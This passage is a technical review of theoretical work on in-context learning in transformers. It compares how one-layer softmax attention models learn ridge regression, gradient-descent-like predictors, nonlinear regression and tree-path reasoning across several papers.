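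The standard Bayesian rule also leads to a penalty of mτ. Akyürek and colleagues note that with Gaussian coefficients and ordinary Gaussian noise, the best possible predictor is ridge regression with a penalty equal to the noise variance divided by the coefficient variance. When they varied both variances, this penalty matched their trained transformers most closely every time. Here the label noise has variance mτ on average and the coefficients have variance one, so the ratio is mτ. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) gives the rule for an objective averaged over the N examples, so its penalty falls in proportion to 1/N, while the benchmark's stays at τ.

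Even the length of λ makes no difference to the best penalty if the features are Gaussian, as they are in the paper's experiments. According to *Optimal Estimation and Prediction for Dense Signals in High-Dimensional Linear Models* (2012), the best ridge penalty for noise of variance one is the number of coefficients divided by their squared length. The noise here has variance τ‖λ‖², so the squared length cancels and leaves mτ. This is a convenient effect of the paper's unusual noise model. (It also means that a non-linear predictor could do somewhat better than ridge regression, because the size of the labels contains information about how noisy they are.)

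Yang and colleagues support their claim with a plot of the mean squared difference between the transformer's limiting prediction and the benchmark, for m = 100, τ = 0.01 and N from 50 to 150. The difference is smallest when N is near 100, and it must be zero at N = 100 because the two penalties are then equal. Both predictions come from formulas, and the comparison does not use the true labels, so the plot cannot show which predictor is more accurate or at what prompt length the transformer predicts best.

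The expected error against the template itself follows a different pattern, because an extra label can never make the best linear predictor worse on average. The predictor could always give that label a weight of zero. For Gaussian features in the setting of the plot, a standard approximation from random-matrix theory puts the transformer's expected squared error on an unlabelled token at about 51 with 50 labels, 9.5 with 100 and 1.9 with 150. Guessing zero would give an error of 100. At 50 and 150 labels, the ends of the plotted range, switching to the benchmark's penalty would raise the error by less than 0.04. Almost all of the error at 50 labels comes from the 50 directions of λ that the prompt contains no information about, and no choice of penalty can supply that information.

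## How does the result compare with other theories of in-context learning?

Theorists first studied what a transformer could compute in context, and then what training makes it compute. *Transformers as Statisticians* extended Akyürek and colleagues' construction for ridge regression to a broad class of standard algorithms. In *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, Guo and colleagues gave a construction for the kind of data that Yang and colleagues later used. In Guo and colleagues' setting, ridge regression on the features with the right penalty achieves the lowest possible average error, and the small transformers they trained came close to it.

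Yang and colleagues contributed a proof about training, whereas a construction shows only that suitable weights exist and an experiment shows only that training produced good weights on one occasion. They say the proof shows that training yields the kind of solution Guo and colleagues had constructed. This is right about the predictions but not about the method, because the one-layer model that Yang and colleagues study cannot redo the regression for new inputs.

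### What earlier training proofs assumed

*In-Context Learning with Representations* includes a table comparing it with six earlier analyses of training. The table's columns are non-linear attention, multiple heads, task shift (test tasks with coefficients unlike those in training), convergence of gradient descent, noisy data and representation learning. Only the paper's own row has a tick in every column.

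Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), for example, studied a single head of linear attention with inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and did not cover representation learning. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, summarize the result by saying that such a model learns preconditioned gradient descent. Its prediction matches that of one gradient step on the prompt's examples, with the step rescaled by a fixed matrix learned in training.

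Yang and colleagues object that Gaussian inputs are unrealistic, because practical tokens come from a fixed dictionary and are often strongly correlated. That is true of a language model's tokens, but each input in these regression problems stands for a whole example, such as a sentence to classify, and nobody can list every possible example in advance. Gaussian inputs also require a model to handle vectors it hasn't seen before, which a fixed dictionary does not.

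Two of the other papers used softmax attention but needed long or specially composed prompts. Hongkang Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied binary classification with one head. Their input patterns were at right angles to each other, and a certain fraction of the prompt's inputs had to share the query's pattern so that the head could copy the label, as in the earlier work by Huang and colleagues. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) trained several heads on several linear regressions at once. They needed long prompts and a restrictive starting point, and the attention spread over inputs similar to the query instead of concentrating on exact matches.

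The tick that Chen and colleagues get for multiple heads needs some qualification. According to He and colleagues, Chen's model has as many heads as regression tasks, and each head learns one task by itself, so the model amounts to a set of single-head models. In Yang and colleagues' model, several heads have to work together on a single prediction.

Kim and Suzuki (2024) have the only other tick for representation learning in the table. Their model puts an infinitely wide fully connected layer before linear attention, and they assume infinitely long prompts. A fully connected layer can compute features for any input vector, including a new one, so their model can learn a feature map in a stronger sense than Yang and colleagues' can. The table doesn't show this difference.

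Yang and colleagues do not assume long prompts, orthogonal inputs or a special initialization. Instead, they assume a fixed dictionary, the same labelled tokens in every prompt and at least as many attention heads as labels. The table has no columns for these last three assumptions. Later papers have relaxed some of them, and the trained models then usually compute something other than ridge regression.

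### Prompts with new inputs

He and colleagues do not use a fixed dictionary. In their main experiments, each prompt contains 40 examples. The inputs are fresh Gaussian vectors in five dimensions, and the labels are a linear function of the inputs plus a little noise. They train one layer of softmax attention with various numbers of heads, starting from random weights.

After training, two numbers describe each head. The first, ω, multiplies the inner product between the query and each input to give the attention scores. The second, μ, multiplies the head's weighted average of the labels. The two always have the same sign. In the two-head model, ω and μ are about 0.13 and 3.5 in one head and −0.13 and −3.5 in the other. The positive head gives slightly more weight to inputs that point in the same direction as the query, and the negative head gives them slightly less.

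When ω is small, the softmax weight on input x_i, for a query x and n examples, is approximately

(1/n) ( 1 + ω (x_i − x̄)ᵀx ),

where x̄ is the average input in the prompt. The negative head has the same expression with −ω. Subtracting its average from the positive head's cancels the constant part and leaves

ŷ ≈ (2μω/n) Σ_i y_i (x_i − x̄)ᵀx.

This is the prediction after one step of gradient descent on the prompt's squared error, starting from zero coefficients, with centred inputs and a step size of 2μω. The rounded values from the experiment give a step size of 0.91, close to the theoretical value of 0.88 for these settings.

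Models with more than two heads learn nearly the same predictor. In a four-head model, one head was positive, two together acted as the negative head, and the fourth contributed almost nothing. Two heads are therefore enough for 40 labels in He and colleagues' model, whereas Yang and colleagues' proof would require 40 heads. The weights in He and colleagues' model all follow one simple rule based on inner products, so the heads don't have to reproduce an arbitrary column of numbers for each query.

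With new inputs, however, the trained models have a higher error than the best ridge regression, though only by a constant factor. Ridge regression corrects for the overlap between the inputs in a prompt by inverting a matrix that depends on them, which a single gradient step does not do. Yang and colleagues can therefore match ridge regression with one layer in good part because they use a fixed set of labelled tokens.

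Attention also has a larger role in this model. The scores start random, form the positive and negative pattern early in training, and grow before shrinking to their final size. In the regime of Theorem 1, by contrast, the attention patterns stay near their random starting values. But He and colleagues have not proved the whole process. They observe the basic form of the weights in experiments, then analyze a simplified loss that has only the two numbers per head and is accurate for long prompts.

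A model can take more than one gradient step if it applies the same layer repeatedly. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, do this for classification. They train a softmax layer to imitate one step of ordinary gradient descent and prove that training converges linearly, partly using a Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality like the one in Theorem 1. But the layer learns normalized gradient descent, in which the size of the gradient does not affect the length of the step. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, also find that models with a single softmax layer, trained for classification, behave much like one gradient step in a space of non-linear features.

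### Functions without a shared basis

Yang and colleagues' model can predict a missing label because all tasks use the same few basis functions. *Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (Li, Duan and Liang, 2025), which Liang also co-wrote, does not require this shared structure. It covers L-Lipschitz functions, whose values at any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs. For each of the K possible inputs, the function's value at some other input must also differ by an amount of that order. The inputs must be well separated but need not be at right angles.

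Without a shared basis, the labels of other inputs only loosely constrain the query's label. If an input at distance 2 from the query has the label 5, and the Lipschitz constant L is 1, the query's label could be anything from 3 to 7. The single attention head therefore learns to copy labels again, which works even for functions that never appeared in training.

The theorems require the number of examples in a prompt to be at least of order K³, because the proof relies on every input appearing in the prompt with close to its expected frequency, about 1/K. The proof allows deviations of up to δ, which is at least √(20K/N) for a prompt of N examples, so δ falls to the order of 1/K only when N reaches the order of K³. For the 200 tokens in Yang and colleagues' main experiment, K³ is 8 million, but they used 30 labels. Li and colleagues tested their own theory with four inputs and 100 examples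 per prompt.

Their main new result is that the speed of learning depends on L. When L is below a threshold, the number of training steps is roughly proportional to 1/L² at a given learning rate, because larger differences between labels make the right input easier to pick out. Above the threshold, the larger gradients require a smaller learning rate, and the bound on training time gains a factor of 1/ε, where ε² is the order of the target loss. In an experiment with cosine functions, the loss came close to zero after about 250 passes through the training data for L = 0.1 and about 200 for L = 1.

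Li and colleagues call their work the first formal analysis of training dynamics for in-context learning of "a broad class of nonlinear regression functions". Yang and colleagues had proved convergence for non-linear regression a year earlier, and described their work as the first to explain generalization from short prompts to unseen examples and tasks. Li and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues' paper among studies of specific function classes, although its representation f can be almost any function of the token. Li and colleagues' claim to be first is more convincing for their step-by-step account of how the attention changes, which Yang and colleagues' proof doesn't provide. The claim doesn't extend to missing labels, because Li and colleagues' proof relies on prompts in which every possible query already has a label.

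### Features computed inside attention

Goel and colleagues have made the most direct criticism of this line of work. In *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention*, they list three limitations of earlier theory and place Yang and colleagues' paper under two of them. One is the use of exact averages, which assumes unlimited training data, and the other is the restriction to a single layer. (The third is replacing softmax with a linear approximation, which Yang and colleagues avoid.)

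Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, address both points, but for a different kind of guarantee. They construct a transformer that computes the features of each input. For polynomials of degree four, the early layers use attention heads that multiply chosen entries of the table to turn an input x into the list φ(x) = (1, x, x², x³, x⁴). The features are exact, and the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the degree. A similar two-layer construction works for piecewise linear functions. The transformer can compute the features of any input in the interval, so it does not need a dictionary.

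A last layer of linear attention then predicts

ŷ = ( (1/n) Σ_i y_i φ(x_i) )ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(x),

where Σ is the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over the input distribution. Least squares would use the average over the prompt's own inputs in place of Σ. The two averages come closer as the prompt grows, which makes the layer's squared error shrink in proportion to 1/n. Five different inputs with noiseless labels are enough for least squares to recover a polynomial of degree four exactly, but this layer generally still makes an error. As in He and colleagues' model, a fixed layer that has to cope with new inputs only approximates the inverse.

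Hsu and colleagues also bound the error of the network in their class that best fits P training prompts. Up to constants, the bound is

1/n + √( n log(n²P) / P ).

The second part of the bound is the error from training on finitely many prompts. It grows with prompt length because the construction needs more heads for longer prompts. Ignoring the logarithm, the number of training prompts, P, has to be about n³ for the second part to be as small as the first, where n is the number of examples in a prompt. For 128 examples, that is about 2 million training prompts. In the paper's experiments at that length, the error fell faster with P than the bound guarantees.

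The number of heads also appears to matter less in practice than in Hsu and colleagues' construction. Models with a fixed four heads showed similar trends to models whose number of heads grew with the prompt, whereas the number of heads mattered a great deal in Yang and colleagues' one-layer experiments. Hsu and colleagues cover finite data, several layers and new inputs, but their bound applies to the best-fitting network. They do not prove that gradient descent finds this network, so they leave open the question about training that Yang and colleagues answered.

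### Inputs unlike those in training

A model that accepts new input vectors can still handle them badly. Deng and colleagues study this for a single softmax head trained on K orthogonal inputs, the setting in which copying works. At test time, they replace all the inputs with K other orthogonal ones but draw the tasks from the same distribution. Every test prompt still contains the query's own label, so the model only has to find it.

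The trained head computes each attention score by projecting the query and a prompt input onto the space that the training inputs span, and taking the inner product of the projections. It then subtracts the product of their components along the average direction of the training inputs, and multiplies the result by a constant. If the new inputs are at right angles to the training space, all the scores are zero and every input gets the same weight, so the prediction is the average label, whatever the query is.

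The same failure can occur inside the training space. Suppose the model learned from the two inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the test inputs are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The first test input is the average direction, so as a query it has a score of zero with both inputs, and the model averages their labels. The second works as well as a training input did. The error therefore depends on each input's position relative to the average as well as on the distance between the old and new inputs.

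Deng and colleagues describe equal attention as no better than random guessing. The expected squared error is then 1 − 1/K, compared with 1 for always predicting zero, so with 200 inputs the prompt is practically useless. After small shifts, however, the error stays of the same order as after training. They also found related patterns in BERT, an older language model. After training on fiction, its error on government, telephone and magazine texts rose as the texts became less similar to the training data, while its error on travel texts stayed within a narrow range.

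These results concern copying, so they don't carry over directly to ridge regression with several heads. But they do show that an attention rule can accept every input vector and still fail on some of them. Deng and colleagues address this by training further on the new inputs. This can also improve performance on the original inputs, but tends to harm it when the shift is large.

### From regression to paths in trees

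Yang, Huang, Liang and Chi have since studied multi-step reasoning. In *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) train a one-layer softmax transformer to find paths in trees. The prompt lists the tree's parent-child connections in random order, along with the root and a goal node. In the easier task, the model must output the path from the goal to the root.

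One attention head is enough to output the path from goal to root. At each step, it finds the connection in which the current node is the child and outputs the parent, which becomes the current node for the next step. The path from root to goal is harder because a parent can have several children, and the model cannot determine which one leads to the goal. The model therefore outputs the path backwards first and then retraces it. A second head tracks the current stage and switches the model to retracing when the path reaches the root.

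The paper keeps the single layer of softmax attention, the exact average loss, the proof that gradient descent reaches a good solution, and a fixed set of symbols. The model can solve new trees of different shapes and sizes, but only if their nodes come from the set used in training. In the experiments, the model was trained only on perfect binary trees, but its test loss still fell to nearly zero on trees whose nodes had up to three children.

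The paper also departs from the regression paper by starting all the trainable weights at zero instead of at random values, and by using one or two heads instead of many random ones. The training proof again assumes that the node vectors are at right angles. The prompt contains every connection the model needs, so each step is closer to copying than to ridge regression. Unlike in the regression paper, the contents of the prompt change completely from one example to the next, and the model has to find the right connection each time.

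Training is also slower than in the regression paper, according to the theorems. The softmax puts all its weight on one connection only in the limit of infinitely large scores, so the attention weights have to keep growing. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on the number of steps needed to reach a training loss of ε is proportional to 1/ε for the backward path and 1/ε^1.5 for the forward one. Reducing the loss tenfold can therefore take about 10 times as many steps for the backward path and 32 times as many for the forward one. In the regression paper, each tenfold reduction of the gap to the lowest loss adds at most a fixed number of steps.
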